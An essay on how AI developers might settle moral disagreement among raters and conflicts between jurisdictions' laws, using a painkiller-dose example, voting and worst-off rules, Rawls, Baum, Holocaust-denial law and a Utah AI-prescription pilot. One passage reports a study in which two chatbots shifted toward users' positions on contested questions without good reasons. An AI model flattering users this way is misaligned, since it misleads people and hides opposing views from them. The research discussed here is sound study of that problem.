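Some moral views may not show up in ratings. Flanigan and Si prove that researchers can't identify certain priorities about a whole policy from separate comparisons, even if they suspect those priorities exist. For example, a rater might care most that the chatbot treats everyone alike, whether their English is fluent or broken. Shown one conversation at a time, this rater might be content with either the dose or the refusal, and would appear to have no preference. But the rater would object strongly if the chatbot gave the dose only to fluent writers. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state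 their priorities in their own words and using those statements to interpret their choices.

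## Whose judgment counts when moral views differ

Suppose a developer has asked the same hundred people the painkiller question several times, clarified the rule, and shown everyone evidence that stating the dose leads to harm 2 per cent of the time. They all accept that figure, but seventy-five still think the chatbot should state the dose and twenty-five think it should refuse. The ratings can confirm that this split is stable, but they can't show which side is right. Whatever the developer decides, some people will be subject to a rule they think is wrong.

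### Why careful people reach different moral conclusions

The political philosopher John Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, argued that free societies should expect lasting moral disagreement. He listed six "burdens of judgment", which lead people to different conclusions even when they are sincere and reason well:

1. The evidence on a question is often complex and conflicting.
2. People who agree about which considerations matter may disagree about how much each one matters.
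3. All concepts are vague to some degree, so people have to interpret them in hard cases.
4. People's life experiences shape how they assess evidence and weigh values, and those experiences differ.
5. Both sides of a question often have good reasons of different kinds, which are difficult to compare.
6. No set of institutions can make room for every value, so a society has to give some of them up.

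The developer has reduced the effects of conflicting evidence and vague wording, but the other burdens remain. An emergency nurse who has treated overdoses may think the harm of an overdose is 200 times as great as the benefit, while someone who cared for a parent in constant pain may think it is only 20 times as great. The developer could not point to a mistake in either judgment.

Rawls called the result reasonable pluralism. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, apply the idea to AI, counting a moral disagreement as reasonable if both worldviews behind it are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as individual rights and tolerance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the origin of the disagreement matters because, if people disagreed only out of prejudice or self-interest, it would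 be hard to see why a rule had to be acceptable to all of them rather than simply correct. According to *Burdens of judgment* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, anyone who accepts the burdens takes on the task of finding justifications that people with other reasonable outlooks could accept.

One objection is that some moral positions are mistaken. A defender of slavery in 1800 could have been sincere, well informed and consistent, and still wrong. A fair procedure can adopt a mistaken view, which a chatbot would then repeat in millions of conversations. Schuster and Kilov give the example of a society in which most people think it right to endanger the old to protect the young, perhaps because their culture glorifies youth. If they are wrong, a system trained on their judgments will learn the error, and collecting more judgments from the same people won't correct it.

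Rawls could accept most of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he never denied that moral questions have correct answers, but set the issue aside because people reasonably disagree about that too. The objection also gives the developer little practical help. Schuster and Kilov point out that a biopsy can settle a dispute between two dermatologists about a mole, but nothing comparable can settle a dispute between two ethicists. The philosopher Peter Singer thought moral philosophers were more likely than other people to be right, because they know the arguments and have time to think, but these philosophers also disagree with each other. The possibility of moral error is a good reason to keep a rule open to revision, but it doesn't show who should overrule whom.

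### When the policymaker has a view too

The person who approves the rule usually has a moral opinion about it. Philosophers have debated how far such a person should defer to an epistemic peer, meaning someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about the question.

David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Neither may say "you must be wrong, because the answer is $43", since that assumes the disputed calculation is correct.

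Adam Elga defends a similar "equal weight view" in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), but argues that it requires less deference in moral disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, such as whether human beings have souls. So neither has reason to think the other equally reliable on the subject, and both can stay fairly confident. His argument seems too convenient, because it lets people dismiss each other more easily the more they disagree.

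Thomas Kelly objects to equal weight itself. Suppose the evidence supports 20 per cent confidence in some claim. One person reads it correctly and arrives at 20, while a peer misreads it and arrives at 80. If both move to 50, the person who reasoned well has to adjust as much as the person who reasoned badly. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly argued that the first person needn't move at all. By 2010 he had softened his position, giving the peer's opinion some weight alongside the original evidence.

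The choice between these views can change the painkiller rule. A policymaker who gives the harm a weight of 20 should accept the answer, because 0.02 × 20 is 0.4, which is less than the benefit of 1. But suppose the nurse persuades the policymaker that there is a 20 per cent chance the correct weight is 200. The expected weight is then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 56, and 0.02 × 56 is 1.12, so the policymaker should refuse. The same is true for any probability above one in six. A 2 per cent chance that the correct weight is 2,000 would also lead to refusal, so this method gives a lot of influence to extreme views that the policymaker barely believes. It also assumes that everyone measures harms and benefits on a common scale.

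Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation of this kind from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. The policymaker has to deal with both. Staying confident for the reasons Kelly gives does not give someone the right to decide for everyone else. Schuster and Kilov separate two reasons for accepting a decision one disagrees with. Passengers defer to a pilot because the pilot probably knows better, while losing voters accept an election because the procedure was fair. Nobody can verify moral expertise, so the policymaker can't offer the twenty-five objectors the first reason and needs a fair procedure to offer them the second.

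### Seven possible procedures

There are several candidates, and each appeals to a different idea of fairness or respect.

| Procedure | What the developer does | Principle behind it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal votes | Adopts the option with the most support | Nobody's moral view is worth more than anyone else's | The same minority can lose every time |
| Worst-off rule | Adopts the option that is best for whoever it suits least | A rule should be defensible to the people with the strongest complaint | People can exaggerate their complaints |
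| Bargaining | Looks for a deal that everyone prefers to having no deal | People should live under terms they would agree to | Anyone who is happy with no deal can hold out |
| Random selection | Draws one person by lot and adopts that person's view | Everyone deserves an equal chance to decide | The draw can pick a very unpopular view |
| Individual choice | Lets users set the rule for their own conversations | Adults are entitled to run their own lives | The user's choice may harm someone else |
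| Presenting several views | Has the chatbot explain the competing positions | People should reach their own moral conclusions | The chatbot may still have to act |
| Deliberation | Has people exchange reasons before they decide | A decision should rest on reasons that others can challenge | It takes time and may leave the split unchanged |

Sometimes a collective verdict is unnecessary because users can choose for themselves or the chatbot can present several views. OpenAI lets users change many of the defaults in its Model Spec, which works well for things like swearing. It works less well for the painkiller question, since a user who plans an overdose would choose the permissive setting. Presenting several views works when someone asks whether chatbots should discuss doses. It doesn't work when someone asks for the dose itself, because a balanced essay that leaves out the figure is still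 a refusal.

The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if nobody agrees. If the chatbot refuses to state the dose until there is a deal, the twenty-five objectors already have what they want and no reason to negotiate. The same is true of the seventy-five supporters if it states the dose in the meantime. Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems estimate what the parties would agree to, using quick rules of thumb when a full negotiation would take too many resources. The developer would still need to decide which default the imagined negotiators start from.

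Deliberation can help even if nobody changes sides, because people may think of an option that wasn't among the original choices. In the painkiller case, someone might suggest that the chatbot give the dose along with an overdose warning and a helpline number.

### Three outcomes from one split

With that compromise added, suppose people score each option from 0 to 10.

| | State the dose | State it with a warning | Refuse |
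| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the 75 supporters | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Each of the 25 objectors | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If every vote counts equally, the chatbot states the dose without a warning. That option wins outright and would also beat either alternative 75 to 25 in a head-to-head vote.

Under a worst-off rule, the chatbot adds the warning because the least satisfied people then score 5, compared with 0 under either of the other options.

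Under random selection, the chatbot has a 75 per cent chance of stating the dose and a 25 per cent chance of refusing. The compromise is never selected, because it is nobody's first choice. The expected score is 7.5 for the supporters and 2.5 for the objectors, so the objectors would do better under the compromise and the supporters worse.

The worst-off rule is very sensitive to how people use the scale. If the objectors think a chatbot must never contribute to an overdose, they will score the compromise at 0 as well, so every option will leave somebody at 0. A common tie-break compares the next-worst-off person, then the next, until the options differ. This eliminates refusal, which leaves seventy-five people at 0, and the plain dose beats the compromise because the supporters like it more. The objectors therefore lose the warning by scoring the compromise at 0. But if the developer allows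 scores below zero, the objectors can make refusal win by giving both versions of the answer −1.

Random selection would be easy to get around if the chatbot drew a new view for every conversation. A user who was refused could ask again, and 98 per cent of users would get the dose within three tries. The developer would have to make one draw and keep the result for a fixed period, such as a year. That could impose the minority's rule on everyone for the whole period, which is hard to defend if this is the only question. Random selection is easier to defend when the same twenty-five people are outvoted on many questions. Over twenty such questions, they could expect to get their way on five, compared with none under majority voting.

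### What the developer still has to decide

It may seem that a developer can avoid moral choices by letting the public decide. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is impossible. Baum was responding to proposals for AI systems that learn their ethics from society. Before such a system can learn anything, its designers have to settle three matters:

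- Standing: whose views to include.
- Measurement: how to find out what those people's views are.
- Aggregation: how to combine the views into one.

Baum uses the example of a self-driving car to show how the result depends on whose views are counted. The car can go faster, which suits its occupants, or use less energy, which suits nearly everyone else. If it learns from its occupants' settings, people outside the car have no say.

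Measurement matters because people don't have one consistent set of values to record. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present. The discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, at which future gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which they are worth nothing. Some of the variation came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much seemed to come from the method of measurement. Similarly, an environmentalist who drives fast will appear to care more about the environment in a survey than in a record of their driving. Someone who objects to the painkiller answer may look up doses on a chatbot at home, and the developer has to decide whether the objection or the behaviour counts as that person's view.

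Combining people's views is difficult even with a simple vote. If one group ranks the dose first, the warning second and refusal last, a second group of the same size ranks the warning, refusal and then the dose, and a third ranks refusal, the dose and then the warning, every option loses to one of the others by two to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then determine the winner. Counting how strongly people feel would break the deadlock, but Baum notes that some people hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade against anything. If two people's protected values conflict, a system that takes both at face value must give infinite weight to each side, and designers who cap those weights misrepresent both people.

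Designers also cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because they would first have to tell it whose opinions to consult about whose opinions count. Baum compares this with women's suffrage, which men had to approve. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum adds that people can manipulate the result, even by changing who makes up the society.

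Baum concludes that the argument strengthens the case for giving AI a fixed ethical view from the start. That would be a reason for a developer to consider such a view, but I don't think it makes the two approaches equal. Choosing a voting rule is a moral decision, but people can discuss it before they know who will win. This gives the losers a reason to accept the result that they wouldn't have if the developer had imposed its own opinion. Baum grants that such methods can at least reduce how much designers impose their own views.

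### Fair principles and fair processes

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) describes the central task as finding fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. He doesn't think this requires identifying the true moral principles. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. It criticises the popular idea that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because that idea gives too little guidance. In the painkiller case, both sides could endorse all three and still disagree about which should give way.

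Their deeper complaint is that such lists don't justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should follow principles that come from fair processes and that people with different values could accept. An assistant's behaviour affects its user, other people and society at large, and according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the principles would set the proper scope of each party's claims.

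But people also disagree about which process is fair. Equal votes, a rule that prioritizes the worst-off, and a lottery are each arguably fair, yet they produced three different answers to the same question. A developer that accepts this account still has to justify choosing one of them.

Schuster and Kilov doubt that a fair process for choosing an AI's principles is enough to give people a political reason to accept its decisions. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed on most of the statements, but two groups differed on others, including whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Schuster and Kilov imagine using principles from such an exercise to train a system that advises judges on sentencing. If the system recommends long sentences for minor drug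 offences, they argue, the voters have no political reason to accept the recommendation, because they could not have foreseen it and can't trace it back to any principle they chose.

This objection has more force against broad principles than against a specific rule. People who vote on whether a chatbot should state a painkiller dose know what they are choosing, and anyone can check afterwards whether the chatbot follows the rule. For decisions that nobody could specify in advance, Schuster and Kilov suggest treating AI somewhat like an unelected official. Public health officials make controversial decisions without a referendum, but elected bodies oversee them indirectly, and the officials must give reasons that people can contest. An AI system could meet the same conditions only if the reasons it gave had actually produced its decision.

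### Which minority views to preserve

A developer who adopts the majority's rule can still keep a record of the minority's reasons. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that dissent is most worth keeping when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on knowledge that comes from a particular social position. They reject the common assumption that dissent matters only on subjective questions. For example, when evaluators look for privacy risks, only one of them may know that someone could identify a person by combining a chatbot's answer with another dataset, and a majority vote would discard that evaluator's warning as an outlier.

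Fazelpour and Fleisher also say that not every minority position is worth preserving, and that demographic quotas are a poor way to find the ones that are. They draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. A standpoint is an understanding of how a form of oppression works, which people develop by reflecting on it and resisting it together. Members of the oppressed group are more likely to have one, but they don't get it automatically, and outsiders can acquire it. Adding more raters from a group may therefore not bring in anyone who has the relevant knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations, and asking raters to justify their judgments so that others can assess their reasons.

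They also argue that a chatbot describing a dispute should give competing views similar space if they are equally well justified. When there is a justified consensus, equal space would make outlying views seem better supported than they are. A chatbot explaining the debate over painkiller answers should therefore give the twenty-five objectors' reasons about as much space as the supporters' reasons, even though the objectors have only a quarter of the votes. It shouldn't give equal space to a claim that the printed dose is wrong.

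### Where these options stand in 2026

Most developers have not adopted any of these procedures for moral disputes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) reports that most alignment techniques train AI either to follow policies companies write or to satisfy the preferences individual users reveal.

Researchers have focused on how a single model might represent many views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026, separates three aims. For the 75/25 split, a chatbot that covers the range of defensible views would describe both positions. One that follows a specified perspective would answer as a supporter or an objector, depending on its instructions. One that matches the population would give the supporters' answer 75% of the time. The survey classified 29 studies that met its criteria, some under more than one aim. It put 18 under matching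 a population, 16 under following a perspective, and only 4 under covering the range of views.

None of these aims determines how much weight a minority should get. The survey notes that if each perspective gets equal weight, the result depends on how the developer divides people into perspectives. If the twenty-five objectors count as one perspective, they get half the weight. If the developer separates those who fear overdoses from those who think only pharmacists should discuss doses, the objectors get two-thirds.

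Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point to a different problem, which is that a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will tell supporters that the dose should be available and objectors that it shouldn't. Its answers as a whole would look balanced, but no user would meet an opposing view. In small tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, the models often moved towards the user's position on contested questions without giving good reasons for the change. The researchers want chatbots to point out conflicts between values, and to change position when a user offers a new argument but not when the user merely insists. This could work alongside a majority-approved rule on doses. The chatbot would state the figure and, if asked, explain why some people think it shouldn't give it.

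### Views that deny other people equal status

Suppose some of the objectors want the chatbot to tell men the dose but refuse to tell women unless their husbands agree. Rawls's *Political Liberalism* would count this view as unreasonable because it denies women the status of free and equal citizens. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he also says that political liberalism does not engage with people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth.

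The case for excluding such views is strongest under a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person. A man who is deeply distressed by women's equality might be the least satisfied person in the sample, and his distress would then decide the policy. Ronald Dworkin identified the general problem in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). People have preferences about their own lives and about what other people should have. If a procedure counts preferences about what others should have, a person's share can shrink because others despise them.

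The case against excluding anyone is that someone has to decide whom to exclude. Baum considers whether designers should leave out "antisocial" people, and points out that ideas of madness and mental illness have changed dramatically over time. A developer who can declare views unreasonable could also do so to ordinary opponents. For example, the developer might class the twenty-five people who want the chatbot to refuse everyone as enemies of personal freedom.

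A developer can avoid much of this danger by screening proposed rules instead of people. It would reject any rule, however popular, that treats some people worse because they are thought to matter less. Everyone, including the person who proposed such a rule, would keep an equal vote on the rest. The developer then wouldn't need to judge anyone's character or motives. The screen should also be narrow. People would still vote on whether AI should prioritise marginalised communities, a question that divided the Americans Anthropic consulted, because people on both sides can believe in equal status and disagree about what it requires.

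Screening rules this way is itself a moral commitment, and people who reject equality won't accept it. But equal votes and the worst-off rule both assume that everyone's interests matter equally, so a developer that uses either has already made that commitment.

### Opinions and personal stakes

The hundred people in the painkiller survey have different amounts to lose. Some have survived an overdose, some live with severe pain, and many will never ask a chatbot about medicine. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on randomness in algorithmic decisions, discusses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, a person whose safety depends on the rule has a stronger claim than someone who merely disapproves of it.

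Weighting votes by stake could reverse the result. If ten of the twenty-five objectors face a serious personal risk, and each of their votes counts k times, the objectors have 15 + 10k votes against 75 and win if k is more than 6. But refusal can also do harm, and a developer who counts only the people harmed by the answer would bias the result toward refusal. If five of the supporters would be left guessing at a dose while in severe pain, their votes should count k times too. The supporters then have 70 + 5k votes, and the objectors win only if k is more than 11. If ten supporters faced that risk, the objectors would lose at any value of k.

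There are two reasons to listen more closely to people who bear the harm, and they support different policies. The first is that these people may know more. An overdose survivor may know whether a helpline number in the reply would have been useless or crucial at the time. This knowledge should change everyone's beliefs about the consequences, but once it has, it is no reason to give the survivor's vote extra weight. The second reason does justify extra weight, because the survivor has more to lose even if everyone knows everything the survivor knows.

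Even then, a developer should avoid counting the same stake twice. If the objectors' scores under a worst-off rule already reflect their fear of an overdose, multiplying their votes as well would give that fear extra influence. People can also overstate their stakes, so it is safer to define what counts as a serious risk, and set k, before anyone knows how the affected people will vote.

Opinions from people with nothing at stake still matter when those who bear the harm can't speak for themselves. In the dispute over how to discipline a pet, the animal has the most to lose but can't give its view. A developer who consulted only the people directly affected would hear from owners who want to hit their dogs but from nobody representing the dogs. For such cases, Baum suggests proxies, people who try to represent the interests of those the developer can't ask. A stranger's objection to cruelty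 would then carry more weight than one person's disapproval, because it would also represent the animal's interests.

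## Conflicts between jurisdictions

People sometimes disagree about how AI should behave because different bodies have already set different rules for them. Similarly, drivers in London and Paris give opposite answers when asked which side of the road to drive on, and both are right. The procedures for settling moral disagreement in the previous section assume instead that one body will set one rule for everyone.

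In one version of the painkiller vote, the thirty objectors live in country B, where a hypothetical law allows only doctors and pharmacists to give dosing advice. The seventy supporters live in country A, which has no such law. Each rater is judging whether a chatbot may give the answer in their own country, so the verdicts don't contradict each other. Clearer wording wouldn't end the split, because each rater already understands the rule in their country and the rules are different.

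### Asking which rule each rater applied

To test for this, the developer asks each rater which rule they applied, checks that the rule exists and covers the case, and counts the votes separately within each jurisdiction. The votes in each row below add up to the same 70/30 split.

| How much the law explains | Accept in A | Reject in A | Accept in B | Reject in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
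| Everything | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Nothing | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Most of it | 66 | 4 | 4 | 26 |

In the first row, two raters from the same country never disagree. In the second, they disagree 42 per cent of the time, as often as two raters from the whole group. In the third, they disagree 11 per cent of the time in A and 23 per cent in B, and eight people's answers need some other explanation. The four who accept the answer in B may not know about the law, or may think it is a bad one.

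A recount alone can mislead, because people in the same country share customs and news as well as laws. If a scandal had made everyone in B wary of chatbots, the pattern in the first row could appear without any law. The developer can check by asking every rater about a user in A and then about a user in B. A rater in B who is applying the law will accept the answer for the user in A, while one who rejects it for both users has an objection that doesn't depend on the law. As with an unclear rule, the developer should also ask separately what the law says and whether it is a good law.

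### Two laws on Holocaust denial

Laws on some kinds of speech differ sharply between countries. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a social media post claiming that the Holocaust never happened. A rater in Berlin says the post is illegal, and a rater in Chicago says it is legal.

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to deny the Nazi genocide publicly or in a meeting in a way that could disturb the public peace. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most false statements from punishment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and a plurality of the justices concluded that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false.

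So both raters are right about the post, but either could easily claim too much. The German law exempts teaching, research and reporting, so a chatbot in Germany may explain what deniers say and why they are wrong. The law also concerns public statements, so the offence probably begins when the user publishes the post, not when the chatbot drafts it in a private conversation. The rater in Chicago can't infer that the chatbot has to write the post, because the First Amendment restrains the government and leaves a private company free to refuse.

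The developer may also have its own rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of its behaviour policy, bans hateful content aimed at protected groups, regardless of country. A rater who accepts the post could therefore be right about American law but wrong about the developer's policy, so the developer has to ask which rule the rater was applying.

### An AI prescription in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

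A rater in Utah could correctly accept one of these AI-written prescriptions while a rater in another state correctly rejected an identical one. Most states' pharmacy and medical laws assume that a licensed human writes the prescription, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles' analysis of an earlier pilot.

Looking up the source of a rule also shows what the rule covers. The earlier pilot began with an agreement between Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the company Doctronic (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The pilot let an AI system renew existing prescriptions but not issue new ones. A rater who relied on it in the spring to approve a new acne prescription would have been wrong, although the same prescription became lawful in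 October. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) explains that when laws change, courts have to apply the version in force when the events happened. A developer who compares ratings from different months should also apply the version in force at the time.

The renewals pilot was also limited to 190 common medications, excluding drugs for pain management, and its system checked that the patient was physically in Utah, according to TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026). A Utah resident on holiday in Nevada would have failed that check.

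Federal law lets pharmacists dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law". This requirement is easy to meet while a physician approves every prescription. In the later stages, someone could argue that the AI is the real prescriber and that Utah alone can't make it a licensed practitioner. The two raters would then disagree about how far a state's authority extends, which a court would have to settle.

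### Territory, nationality and effects

Lawyers often use "jurisdiction" in a narrower sense than the one used here. Linna and Linna distinguish a court's authority to hear a case from the choice of which country's law governs it. A Finnish court may have authority over a dispute and still have to decide it under German law. For an AI developer, the more pressing problem is usually working out which country's rules cover an output.

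Countries claim authority to make rules on three main grounds. A territorial claim covers whatever happens inside a country's borders. A nationality claim covers a country's own citizens wherever they are, as when the United States taxes Americans who live abroad. An effects-based claim covers conduct elsewhere that causes substantial harm inside the country.

These claims can overlap. A German citizen in Chicago might use a California company's chatbot, running on a server in Ireland, to write a post denying the Holocaust that people read in Berlin. Illinois, California or Ireland could claim jurisdiction based on territory, and Germany could claim it based on the author's nationality and the post's effect on the German public.

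*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to make AI systems follow the law, lists similar options: the place where the system operates, its servers, its developer or deployer, its user, and the people its actions affect. It doesn't pick one or say whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. It suggests that systems could combine location data with information about the user and any contract that names the applicable law, then consult an up-to-date database of that place's rules. Developers would need to test how often a system identifies the right law, because a chatbot that wrongly places a user in Austria instead of Germany would consult the wrong rules, however accurate its database.

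Courts and companies faced this problem long before chatbots. In 2000, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from viewing Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Yahoo objected that it couldn't tell where its users were. A panel of experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses, and nearly 90 per cent if it also asked people to declare their nationality. Yahoo soon banned most such items from all its auctions. Location data have improved since then, but users can still disguise their location, so companies can't separate them perfectly by country.

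### False and true conflicts

Two laws can differ without both having a reason to apply. The American legal scholar Brainerd Currie developed this idea in the 1950s, partly from a nineteenth-century case about a married woman in Massachusetts who guaranteed her husband's debts to a firm in Maine. At the time, Maine enforced such guarantees and Massachusetts did not. Currie considered the purpose of each law, which was to protect married women in Massachusetts and lenders in Maine.

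| Woman's home | Lender's home | States with a reason to apply their law | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | False conflict |
| Maine | Maine | Maine | False conflict |
| Massachusetts | Maine | Both | True conflict |
| Maine | Massachusetts | Neither | A gap that neither law was meant to fill |

If a Maine couple and a Maine lender happen to sign their papers in Boston, Massachusetts has no real reason to interfere. The painkiller question can be treated the same way. Country B's law exists to protect patients in B, so if the developer is based in B but the user lives in A, B has little reason to forbid the answer, and the developer should apply A's rule.

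For true conflicts, Currie thought courts should generally apply their own state's law, because judges should not decide which state's policy matters more. That rule makes some sense for a court, but a developer that copied it would apply its home country's law to users everywhere.

The US Supreme Court has used "true conflict" in another sense. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London insurers argued that American competition law shouldn't apply to conduct that was lawful in Britain. The court found no true conflict because British law didn't require the insurers to do what American law forbade, so they could obey both by stopping the conduct.

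The reporting rules for AI developers are compatible in this sense. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally allows 15 days. A developer that informs both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines, though this isn't a false conflict in Currie's sense, because both states have a reason to want the report. However, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California requires the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

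Following the strictest rule works well for deadlines because California loses nothing when a report arrives early, though the developer may have to correct it later. It works much less well for speech. No country requires a chatbot to write a post denying the Holocaust, so a developer could satisfy German and American law by refusing everywhere. But if the developer applied the strictest rule to every subject, the most restrictive country would set the rule for the world. One government's ban on criticising its king would keep the chatbot from helping anyone criticise him, even in countries where the law protects their right to do so.

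### What OpenAI promises to keep the same everywhere

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) presents localisation as a way for countries that can't build their own leading models to adapt an existing one. In Estonia, for example, the company was testing a version of ChatGPT for students that followed the local curriculum.

OpenAI says that in every deployment, it won't let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people or exclude them on a large scale. It makes further promises for its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing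 the information. The answer must also identify anything the law required ChatGPT to add.

In country B, ChatGPT might therefore say that it has left out a dosage figure because local law reserves dosing advice for doctors and pharmacists. The user would at least know that the figure exists and whom to ask. But OpenAI also promises easy access to "safety-critical information", which could well include a maximum dose. If it does, ChatGPT should state the figure despite the law.

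The February post makes the promise about facts sound firmer than it is. The 2025 *Model Spec* also says that localisation should never override the binding rules, but it makes an exception for "legal compliance" that the post's corresponding promise omits. A government that can't get a more flattering account of its history as a matter of local taste may still be able to get part of the account removed by passing a law. The user's main protection is then the promise to disclose omissions.

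That protection may be weaker in other companies' products. In its list of basic principles, OpenAI encourages but doesn't require businesses that build on its models to follow the consumer promises. The section on obeying the law contains a similar disclosure rule without that limit, so an outside business could reasonably wonder which applies.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz reports that these basic principles did not change. He also notes that the new text puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law when it explains the purpose of the strictest rules. The exception for legal compliance therefore still seems to stand. None of this shows that the models behave as the Spec promises, and Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that they "do not yet fully reflect" it.

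### Hospitals, professions and private life

Hospitals and professional bodies, like countries and states, have authority over only some people or subjects. If a hospital forbids its staff to give doses by telephone, a nurse there can correctly reject the painkiller answer from the hospital's own chatbot, but would be wrong to apply the rule to a public chatbot. Similarly, a professional body may require its pharmacists to ask about other medicines before recommending a dose, but that duty does not apply to a newspaper health columnist.

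Individuals have areas of authority too. The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that rights such as privacy and private property work partly as jurisdictions. Each person decides certain matters for themselves, so people who disagree can live together without having to agree on every subject. For instance, two people who disagree about whether a chatbot should write erotic fiction can each choose a setting for their own account. On this view, a poll about what strangers should read in private concerns a matter outside the respondents' authority.

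Deciding which body should make a rule can be harder than applying the rule. One guide is subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body should act only when smaller ones can't deal with a problem adequately. The Treaty on European Union uses it to limit the Union's powers in areas it shares with its member states. Applied to chatbots, subsidiarity would let users decide whether a chatbot swears, hospitals set the tone of their own chatbots, and whoever licenses prescribers decide whether a chatbot may prescribe. Rules on helping with cyberattacks would have to come from a much larger body, because the victims could be anywhere.

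Smaller bodies are not always kinder or wiser, though. A local council may treat a minority worse than a national government would. In a household, one member may control what the others can ask a chatbot. Subsidiarity is a reason to start with the smallest competent body, but the people under its rules still need some protection from it.

### When the law itself is wrong

The obvious objection to deferring to local law is that a government can have legal authority to make a rule it has no moral right to impose. The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin wrote that "the existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another". China's 2023 rules for generative AI, for example, require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". A rater in Beijing may be right that the law requires a chatbot to avoid certain political subjects, but that doesn't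 show it is acceptable to keep people ignorant of them.

The case for deferring to the law is also weaker where the public has no say in making it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* bases much of its argument on the legitimacy of laws made through open and accountable processes in democracies. Even in democracies, it treats the law as a minimum standard for how AI systems should behave, which developers can add to.

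One reply is that developers can defer to local law within limits set by human rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict that freedom only by law, and only when necessary for purposes such as protecting other people's rights or public health. The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights ask companies to obey local laws and, where the two conflict, to honour human rights as far as they can. Country B could defend its dosing law as a health measure, but a ban on reporting the number of overdose deaths would be much harder to defend.

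Human-rights bodies sometimes disagree about which speech a state may punish. In 1996, the UN Human Rights Committee accepted France's conviction of the academic Robert Faurisson for denying the Holocaust. In 2011, the same committee said that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant it oversees, but the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly rejected complaints from people convicted of Holocaust denial. A developer therefore can't easily show that either Germany's ban on Holocaust denial or the American protection of such speech falls outside the limits of human-rights law, which is a reason to respect each where it applies.

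This reply also gives private companies a good deal of power, because they would have to decide which governments' laws to resist. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises the related worry that if the company trained its models to obey only instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Published human-rights standards don't remove that problem, but they let outsiders criticise a company's choices by a standard it didn't write.

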